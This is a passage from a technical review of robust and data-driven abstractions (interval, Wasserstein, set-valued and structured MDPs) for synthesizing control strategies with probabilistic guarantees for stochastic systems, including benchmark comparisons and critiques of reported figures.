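In the example above, the best multiplier is 5. Probability in the good cell then contributes the same amount whether it stays (1) or moves to the middle (0.5 + 5 × 0.1), and the bound is 0.80 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.70, the exact answer. A multiplier of 4 gives a bound of 0.65. Any multiplier gives a valid lower bound, so the result is still valid if the search stops early.

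Gracia and colleagues report that the dual method gave the same results as a general linear programming solver and ran about 400 times faster. The time for one synthesis run fell from 10.1 hours to 76 seconds.

### Strategies with and without a deadline

With a deadline, the best mode can depend on how many steps remain, so an optimal strategy for a finite horizon generally has to track the number of steps left. On the last step, a risky mode with some chance of reaching the goal is better than a careful one that cannot get there in time. With ten steps left, the careful mode may be better.

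Without a deadline, the remaining problem is the same each time the system visits a cell. Gracia and colleagues prove that robust value iteration converges to the best worst-case probability and that a stationary strategy, which always chooses the same mode in the same cell, achieves it.

Choosing any mode with the best value in each cell doesn't always produce that strategy. Suppose one mode moves the system from its current cell to the goal with certainty, while another leaves it in place. The cell has value 1, and both modes achieve it in the calculation because staying preserves the cell's value, but a strategy that always stays never reaches the goal. The paper therefore works backwards from the goal. Among the modes with the best value, it picks one that has a positive chance of moving to an already processed cell, whatever the adversary does.

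As in the 2015 framework, a second value iteration against the most favourable adversary gives an upper bound. The two bounds hold for the real system under every noise distribution in the ball. The adversary may choose a different distribution at each step, although the real noise is assumed to have only one. This lowers the guarantee but extends it to noise whose distribution changes over time within the ball.

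### What a larger radius costs

In the first case study, a point can be steered in eight directions across a unit square with obstacles. The nominal distribution consists of ten samples from a mixture of two Gaussians. The printed equation moves the point one unit per step, which would take it from the centre out of the square in any direction, so the experiments must have used a shorter step.

The 2023 paper includes a run with radius zero, which treats the ten samples as the exact distribution. The lower bound was 1 from every starting cell. Gracia and colleagues point out that this result is unrealistic, since ten samples cannot justify certainty.

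The next table gives the journal version's results. The average gap is the difference between the upper and lower bounds, averaged over all cells.

| System | Deadline (steps) | States | Radius | Average gap | Synthesis time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight directions | 40 | 1,601 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 76 s |
| Eight directions | 40 | 1,601 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 94 s |
| Eight directions | 40 | 1,601 | 0.015 | 0.33 | 93 s |
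| Eight directions, plain IMDP | 40 | 1,601 | 0.005 | 0.83 | 3.9 s |
| Four nonlinear modes | 15 | 1,601 | 0.050 | 0.25 | 22 s |
| Five linear modes, small noise | None | 3,601 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 19.5 min |
| Five linear modes, large noise | None | 3,601 | 0.0013 | 0.47 | 42 min |

The gap grows quickly with the radius because the adversary's budget is the square of the radius. The cells in the first system have side 0.025, so the adversary can move 4% of the probability across the full width of a cell when the radius is 0.005, and 36% when it is 0.015. The upper bound and the strategy barely changed between these runs, so in this example the radius mainly affected the probability of success the method could certify, not how the system behaved.

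The plain IMDP was much faster to solve but gave almost no useful guarantee. In the 2023 simulations, no trajectory completed the task under its strategy, while every trajectory did under the robust MDP strategies.

The five-mode system tests robustness to changes in the noise rather than to a shortage of data. Its nominal distribution is a known Gaussian, and the radius of 0.013 covers Gaussians with 1.7 times the nominal covariance, or a standard deviation about 30% larger. Almost all simulated trajectories succeeded. In the last run, the noise was far larger and the simulated success rate averaged 0.802. The gap was wide even though the radius was a tenth as large, so coarse cells and strong noise can widen the gap as much as uncertainty about the distribution does.

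Gracia and colleagues also gave the eight-direction system a temporal logic task. It had to reach a charger, drying off on a carpet first if it crossed water. The resulting strategy has one part for when the system is dry and another for when it is wet. Synthesis took 2.78 minutes, with an average gap of 0.01.

All these guarantees depend on the ball containing the true distribution. In the experiments based on samples, the authors treated the radius as a tuning parameter, so the choice of 0.005 for ten samples comes with no confidence level.

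### Choosing the radius from data

In *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024), Gracia, Boskos and colleagues derive the radius from the number of samples. The dynamics are still known, but the noise w no longer has to be additive. For example, w can be a gust of wind whose drag on a pendulum depends on the pendulum's speed. The method needs independent samples of w, which one can often recover by comparing observed states with the known dynamics.

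The noise must stay within a known bounded set. If that set has diameter φ and the noise has d components, the ball around N samples contains the true distribution with confidence 1 − β when its radius is

ε = g^(1/s) + φ√d · (2 ln(1/β)/N)^(1/(2s)).

Here g is a published bound on the expected transport cost between the samples and the true distribution, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term accounts for the chance that the samples are unusually far from the true distribution. A Lipschitz constant L limits how far a change in the noise can move the next state, so the adversary's budget becomes (Lε)ˢ.

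This construction keeps confidence in the data separate from the randomness at each step, unlike the 2021 Gaussian process method. The probability that the ball does not contain the true distribution is at most β, and it is counted only once for all cells and steps together.

Gracia and colleagues set the confidence to 1 − 10⁻⁹ and s to 1. For the pendulum, with 10,000 samples, the radius was 0.177, about 0.13 of it from the second term. Using every sample in the abstraction would have taken too long, so they grouped the samples into a few dozen clusters and enlarged the radius slightly to cover the difference. With 40,000 cells, the average gap was 0.744 for 10,000 samples, 0.076 for 100,000 and zero for a million.

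A car model with three state variables was much harder. With 500 million samples, the average gap was still 0.447, and building the abstraction took more than seven and a half hours. The gap was already down to 0.517 with 10 million samples, so collecting more data was no longer an effective way to narrow it.

### Estimating each transition from samples

Later that year, Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, dropped the ball and the need for a known bound on the noise. They estimate the transition probabilities directly. For each sample, they compute where the whole starting cell would land. The fraction of samples for which it lands entirely inside a target gives a lower bound, and the fraction for which it touches the target gives an upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of

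√(ln(2/β)/(2N))

on either side, where β is now the chance that a single interval is wrong. To be confident in all the intervals together, the method divides the allowed failure probability among them.

In the earlier 2024 paper, Gracia and colleagues objected to this kind of bound because a finer grid has more transitions, which lowers the overall confidence. However, the margin needs to widen only slightly to compensate, because β appears inside a logarithm. With 100,000 samples and an overall confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the margin is 0.010 for one interval and 0.014 for ten million.

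The margin causes a more serious problem in a plain IMDP. Every cell gets an upper bound of at least 0.014, including cells that no sample comes near. The adversary can then assign all the probability to as few as 73 worthless cells. Gracia and colleagues prevent this by learning a region that contains nearly all the noise and by bounding the probability of reaching groups of cells, in a two-layer model.

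They compared this method with their own Wasserstein method at the same confidence level. Times include both abstraction and synthesis.

| System | Method | States | Samples | Average gap | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | Direct estimates | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.003 | 4.3 |
| Pendulum | Wasserstein | 40,000 | 1 million | 0 | 66.4 |
| Car, 3 variables | Direct estimates | 59,320 | 1 million | 0.156 | 86.5 |
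| Car, 3 variables | Wasserstein | 64,000 | 500 million | 0.447 | 500.8 |
| Multiplicative noise | Direct estimates | 9,220 | 472,200 | 0.243 | 0.9 |
| Multiplicative noise | Wasserstein | 10,000 | 466,000 | 0.323 | 17.0 |
| Car, 2 variables, temporal logic | Direct estimates | 3,600 | 10 million | 0.000 | 4.7 |
| Car, 2 variables, temporal logic | Wasserstein | 3,600 | 10 million | 0.030 | 3.1 |

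Direct estimates usually need far fewer samples for a comparable or better result. The two-layer model explains only part of this advantage. In the multiplicative-noise example, a version without bounds on groups of cells still had an average gap of 0.256, well below the Wasserstein result.

Some of the smallest sample sizes in the paper do not support the stated confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹. At that confidence, the paper's formula requires about 21,400 samples to learn a region that contains 99.9% of the noise, but the pendulum results include runs with 5,000 and 10,000. With 10,000 samples, the confidence in the region is about 99.995%, which may be enough in practice. The pendulum run in the table has enough samples for the stated confidence.

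The Wasserstein ball still has one advantage over direct estimates, which apply only to the distribution that produced the samples. A user who expects the noise to change after the data were collected can enlarge the ball's radius to cover the change.

### The scenario approach

Thom Badings and colleagues at other universities had already derived intervals directly from samples. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021) and a longer paper, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), use the scenario approach, which bounds the probability of an event from a finite set of samples. The resulting intervals contain the true transition probabilities with a chosen confidence level, and more samples make them narrower.

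The result is an ordinary IMDP, so existing solvers apply. Badings and colleagues report benchmarks with hundreds of millions of transitions. Like the Wasserstein method, theirs needs no explicit formula for the noise distribution, but it covers a narrower class of systems. Gracia and colleagues describe this line of work as specific to linear systems or additive noise, so they left it out of their experiments. Their results therefore do not show which method is tighter on a problem that both can handle.

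Theory suggests that scenario bounds, which rest on the binomial distribution, are tighter than Hoeffding's inequality for cells that few samples reach. If none of 10,000 samples lands in a cell, an exact binomial calculation limits the probability of reaching that cell to about 0.002 at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, whereas Hoeffding's inequality limits it to 0.033. Since most samples miss a typical cell, the tighter limit would leave the adversary much less probability to spread among low-value cells.

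Sampling can also replace knowledge of the dynamics. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) presents an IMDP method that needs only samples of the system and a Lipschitz constant. The noise must be additive, and the method needs so much data that it works only for systems with few state variables.

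## Replacing plain intervals with tighter models, 2023 to 2026

Transition probabilities can be hard to compute even when the dynamics and the noise distribution are both known, because nonlinear systems and non-Gaussian noise rarely allow an exact formula. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (Skovbekk, Laurenti, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need for one by dividing the noise values into pieces, just as the abstraction already divides the state space into cells.

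### Cutting up the noise

The next state is f(x, w), where f can be any known function and w is the noise. For each cell and noise piece, the method computes an image, which contains every point that some state in the cell can reach under some noise value in the piece. As with the direct estimates from samples, what matters is whether the image lies inside the target cell or only touches it. The transition's bounds are

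- lower bound: the total probability of the pieces whose image lies inside the target;
- upper bound: the total probability of the pieces whose image touches the target.

Standard reachability software can compute the images. An image that is too large widens the interval but keeps it valid.

With additive noise in one dimension, splitting the noise values into three pieces is enough for each pair of cells. If f sends the starting cell to [C, D] and the target is [A, B], the state always lands in the target when the noise is between A − C and B − D, and never does when the noise is outside the range from A − D to B − C. For the remaining noise values, the outcome depends on the starting point. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the right cell's image before noise is [0.2, 0.4], which gives a probability interval of [0.341, 0.819] for the move to the left cell. This is wider than the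 exact interval, [0.477, 0.683], because the method effectively lets the adversary pick a different starting point for each noise value.

The loss can be small in practice. Skovbekk and colleagues found that their guarantees for a linear system differed from those of a method designed for such systems by 0.0008 on average and 0.02 at most. They also verified systems that the specialised method could not handle, including one whose noise multiplies the state and a chaotic oscillator, which took 4.5 hours. All the systems they tested had a single mode, but handling a switched system only requires repeating the computation for each mode.

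They also tried merging several successor cells into one larger target, since more images fit inside it. In a system learned from 200 samples, merging raised the guarantees of eight cells by an average of ten percentage points without splitting any cell.

### What groups of cells add

In *Beyond Interval MDPs*, Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) use a small example to explain why such groups help. The noise has five pieces, each with probability 1/5, and the i-th piece can move the state from cell s1 to either sᵢ or sᵢ₊₁. No piece sends all of s1 into a single cell, so the lower bound on every transition probability from s1 is 0. The upper bounds are 1/5 for s1 and s6 and 2/5 for the four cells between them.

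Suppose s5 and s6 have value 1 and the other cells 0. The interval adversary can put 1/5 of the probability on s1 and 2/5 each on s2 and s3, which makes the expected value 0. The real system cannot behave this way, because the fifth noise piece always leads to s5 or s6.

In 2024, Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues introduced a two-layer model, which adds intervals for non-overlapping groups of cells, such as {s1, s2}, {s3, s4} and {s5, s6}. A multi-interval model also allows overlapping groups. A natural choice is one group per noise piece, containing the cells that that piece's image touches.

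A set-valued Markov decision process (SMDP) uses the same groups but assigns each a fixed probability, that of the noise piece, instead of an interval. After the process moves to a group, the adversary picks a cell within it. Trevizan, Cozman and de Barros used a similar model for planning in 2007, and Gracia and Lahijanian adapted it for abstracting continuous systems.

The table shows the expected value that each model guarantees from s1.

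| Cells with value 1 | Intervals | Two-layer | Multi-interval | Set-valued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s5, s6 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| s4, s5 | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| s4, s5, s6 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

In the last row, the multi-interval model requires a probability of at least 1/5 in {s4, s5} and at least 1/5 in {s5, s6}. The adversary can meet both requirements by putting 1/5 in s5. But the requirements come from two different noise pieces, so the true total in {s4, s5, s6} is at least 2/5. An extra bound on {s4, s5, s6} would fix this case, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of cells.

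Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the SMDP is at least as tight as any multi-interval model built from the same cells and noise pieces. For any group of cells, the SMDP counts the full probability of a noise piece whose image lies inside the group and none of the probability of a piece whose image misses it. Every distribution the SMDP allows therefore satisfies the interval for that group, whichever groups the multi-interval model uses.

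The adversary's problem is also simple. For each noise piece c, the worst choice is the lowest-valued cell in its group Q(c), so the expected value is

Σ P(c) · min { V(s′) : s′ in Q(c) }.

For the last row of the table, this is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 2/5. The multi-interval model instead needs a linear programming solver, whose running time grows with the cube of the number of possible successors.

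The proof does not cover intervals computed from an exact formula, which can be tighter. In the one-dimensional example, if the left cell has value 1 and everything else has value 0, the exact intervals guarantee 0.477 from the right cell. An SMDP can guarantee at most 0.341, however finely it divides the noise. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the 2019 method may therefore be the better choice on a coarse grid.

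### The 2025 benchmarks

Gracia and Lahijanian compared the IMDP and SMDP on two versions of a unicycle, a simple model of a wheeled robot. They averaged the guaranteed and simulated success probabilities over 100 random cells, and averaged the gap between the upper and lower bounds over all cells outside the goal. Each pair below lists the IMDP result first and the SMDP result second.

| System | States | Noise pieces | Guaranteed success | Simulated success | Average gap | Synthesis (min) |
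| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2D unicycle | 901 | 145 | 0.645 / 0.923 | 0.996 / 0.999 | 0.156 / 0.083 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| 2D unicycle | 5,626 | 145 | 0.957 / 0.984 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.048 / 0.020 | 16.9 / 4.5 |
| 3D unicycle | 27,001 | 37 | 0.048 / 0.411 | 0.866 / 0.913 | 0.885 / 0.558 | 4.7 / 10.6 |
| 3D unicycle | 27,001 | 101 | 0.479 / 0.707 | 0.880 / 0.909 | 0.497 / 0.260 | 6.8 / 24.4 |

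The 0.645 in the first row looks too low. The IMDP's upper bounds averaged 1.000 and its average gap was 0.156, which implies an average guarantee of about 0.84. The average over a random sample of 100 cells should not differ from that by 0.2. The SMDP still gives the better guarantee, but its advantage in this row is probably closer to 0.08 than to 0.28.

In three dimensions, the SMDP's advantage is large and the figures are consistent. The simulated success rates differ much less than the guarantees. With 37 noise pieces, the IMDP strategy succeeded in 87% of simulations, although its guarantee was only 5%. The SMDP therefore mainly improves the guarantee a designer can prove, and improves the strategy itself only a little.

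The multi-interval model came close to the SMDP's guarantees in two dimensions but was far slower in three. Synthesis took 348 minutes with 37 noise pieces and exceeded the six-hour limit with 65.

The IMDPs in this comparison came from noise partitioning. The 2D unicycle is linear with Gaussian noise, so exact intervals should be available for it, but Gracia and Lahijanian did not test them. They also ran every method in MATLAB on a single processor thread, so the times do not reflect existing fast software for IMDPs.

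A temperature model with one variable per room shows how the computation required grows with dimension. The task was to verify a given controller over 15 steps.

| Rooms | States | Noise pieces | Average gap | Solving time (s) | Memory (MB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 145 | 17 | 0.031 / 0.013 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| 3 | 1,729 | 65 | 0.066 / 0.015 | 1.6 / 5.9 | 4 / 4 |
| 4 | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 / 0.021 | 67 / 409 | 200 / 544 |

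The IMDP's gap more than doubled with each added room, while the SMDP's barely grew. But each room multiplies the number of cells by about 12 and the number of noise pieces by about 4. Images also touch more cells in higher dimensions, since an image that crosses one border in every coordinate touches 4 cells in two dimensions and 16 in four. The SMDP stores a cell once for every group that contains it, so its memory use grows faster than the IMDP's.

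### Whether smaller cells close the gap

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) show in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* that making the cells smaller, the usual response to a loose guarantee, can fail for IMDPs built by noise partitioning.

Suppose a mode halves all distances before adding noise. A cell of width h then has an image of width h/2. That image lies inside a given target cell for a range of noise values of width h/2, and touches the target for a range of width 3h/2. On a fine grid, each probability interval therefore runs from about half the true probability to about one and a half times it, and smaller cells do not change this ratio. If the true chance of reaching the goal in one step is 0.5, the adversary can lower it to about 0.25.

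If a mode stretches distances, the image is wider than the target cell and every lower bound is zero. In the paper's counterexample, half of the noise leads to the goal, yet the bounds on the success probability stay at 0 and 1 on every fine enough grid. The theorem assumes a stretching mode, but the halving example shows that contracting modes can have a milder form of the same problem.

The exact intervals for linear systems do not have this defect, because their width shrinks faster than the probabilities. SMDPs also avoid it, because the adversary can move a noise piece's probability only within that piece's group, and the groups shrink as the cells and noise pieces do. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that any two distributions the adversary can choose in the same state and mode are within Wasserstein distance (4L + 2)η of each other, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and η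 is half the diameter of the largest cell. As η goes to zero, the upper bound, the lower bound and the strategy's success probability all converge to the true optimum for any LTLf task with a deadline.

The result requires bounded noise and a next state with a bounded probability density. The density condition excludes systems in which one coordinate receives no noise, including the two-dimensional system used in the five-piece example.

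In a one-dimensional temperature test, eight rounds of refinement brought the SMDP's gap below two percentage points, while the IMDP's gap did not improve. For a two-dimensional cart, the IMDP's bounds stayed close to [0, 1] over much of the state space. Refinement did help the IMDP in the 2025 benchmark, where its gap for the 2D unicycle fell from 0.156 to 0.048 as the cells shrank.

SMDPs also need the exact probability of each noise piece, which a user with only data does not have. Gracia and Lahijanian suggest that multi-interval models may work better in that case. In *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2025), they instead learn the whole transition kernel from observed transitions. The method represents the distribution of the next state as a function in an RKHS and builds a robust MDP that accounts for both learning error and cell size. It keeps confidence in the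 data separate from the success probability, but it again assumes that the true object lies in the chosen function space.

### Storing probabilities by coordinate

Other researchers have worked directly on the growth with dimension. In *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2024) store separate probability intervals for each coordinate of the next state and multiply them to get joint probabilities.

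With 20 cells per coordinate in four dimensions, a plain IMDP may need 160,000 intervals for each state and mode, one for every possible next cell. The structured model needs 4 × 20 = 80. It still has 160,000 states, so its size also grows exponentially with dimension, but much more slowly.

The structured model can also be tighter. Suppose each of two coordinates moves left with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and success requires only that the first moves left. Multiplying the bounds gives each of the four combined outcomes the interval [0.16, 0.36]. An ordinary IMDP adversary can then set both successful outcomes to 0.16, for a total success probability of 0.32. The structured adversary must choose a probability for the first coordinate, so the success probability cannot fall below 0.4.

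Because the probabilities multiply, the adversary's problem is no longer a single linear program. Mathiesen and colleagues break it into a series of smaller linear programs. They report guarantees above 0.95 for systems with six and seven variables, where existing methods gave trivial results.

The saving depends on the noise being independent in each coordinate. Mathiesen and colleagues assume the next state follows a Gaussian distribution with independent coordinates, or a mixture of such distributions. A mixture can approximate any distribution, but that may take many components. A change of coordinates can sometimes make the noise independent, as in the 2019 method for linear systems. It is less likely to help with a car whose random speed changes affect both position coordinates.

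Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, build a similar model from data when neither the dynamics nor the noise distribution is known. The user must supply a Lipschitz bound for each coordinate, and each coordinate must have its own independent noise source. Nazeri and colleagues prove that, on a given grid, their product construction requires the coordinates to be independent.

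The method estimates far fewer probabilities, so each estimate can use a larger share of the allowed failure probability, and the adversary has fewer statistical margins to exploit. Nazeri and colleagues tested it on five systems with up to four variables. Compared with the plain IMDPs of *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, it raised guaranteed success probabilities by up to 25 percentage points and used up to 23 times less memory.

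SMDPs do not require independent noise, so they apply to a wider class of systems than the structured models. Gracia and Lahijanian cite the structured models but omit them from their 2025 benchmarks, so those results do not show which approach is better when the noise is independent.

### Leaving room to reduce costs

A tighter model still usually produces one strategy, fixed before the system starts running. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves no room to save energy or time during operation. An engineer who needs a success probability of only 0.9 may prefer saving energy or time to exceeding that threshold.

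Riccardi and colleagues' abstraction links each action to a set of control inputs, such as all steering and speed commands close to a central value, and its intervals cover every input in the set. The resulting strategy therefore allows a range of inputs in each state, any of which preserves the guarantee. While the system runs, model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, looks for the lowest-cost allowed input. If it finds no solution, the controller can apply any input from the set. In experiments, they report lower costs than a standard IMDP method, with slightly weaker guarantees.

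Lahijanian's 2024 shield is a partial exception, because the neural controller can pursue other objectives, such as saving energy, when choosing among the actions the shield allows. But the shield guarantees only safety, whereas Riccardi and colleagues' method also guarantees that the system reaches its goal.
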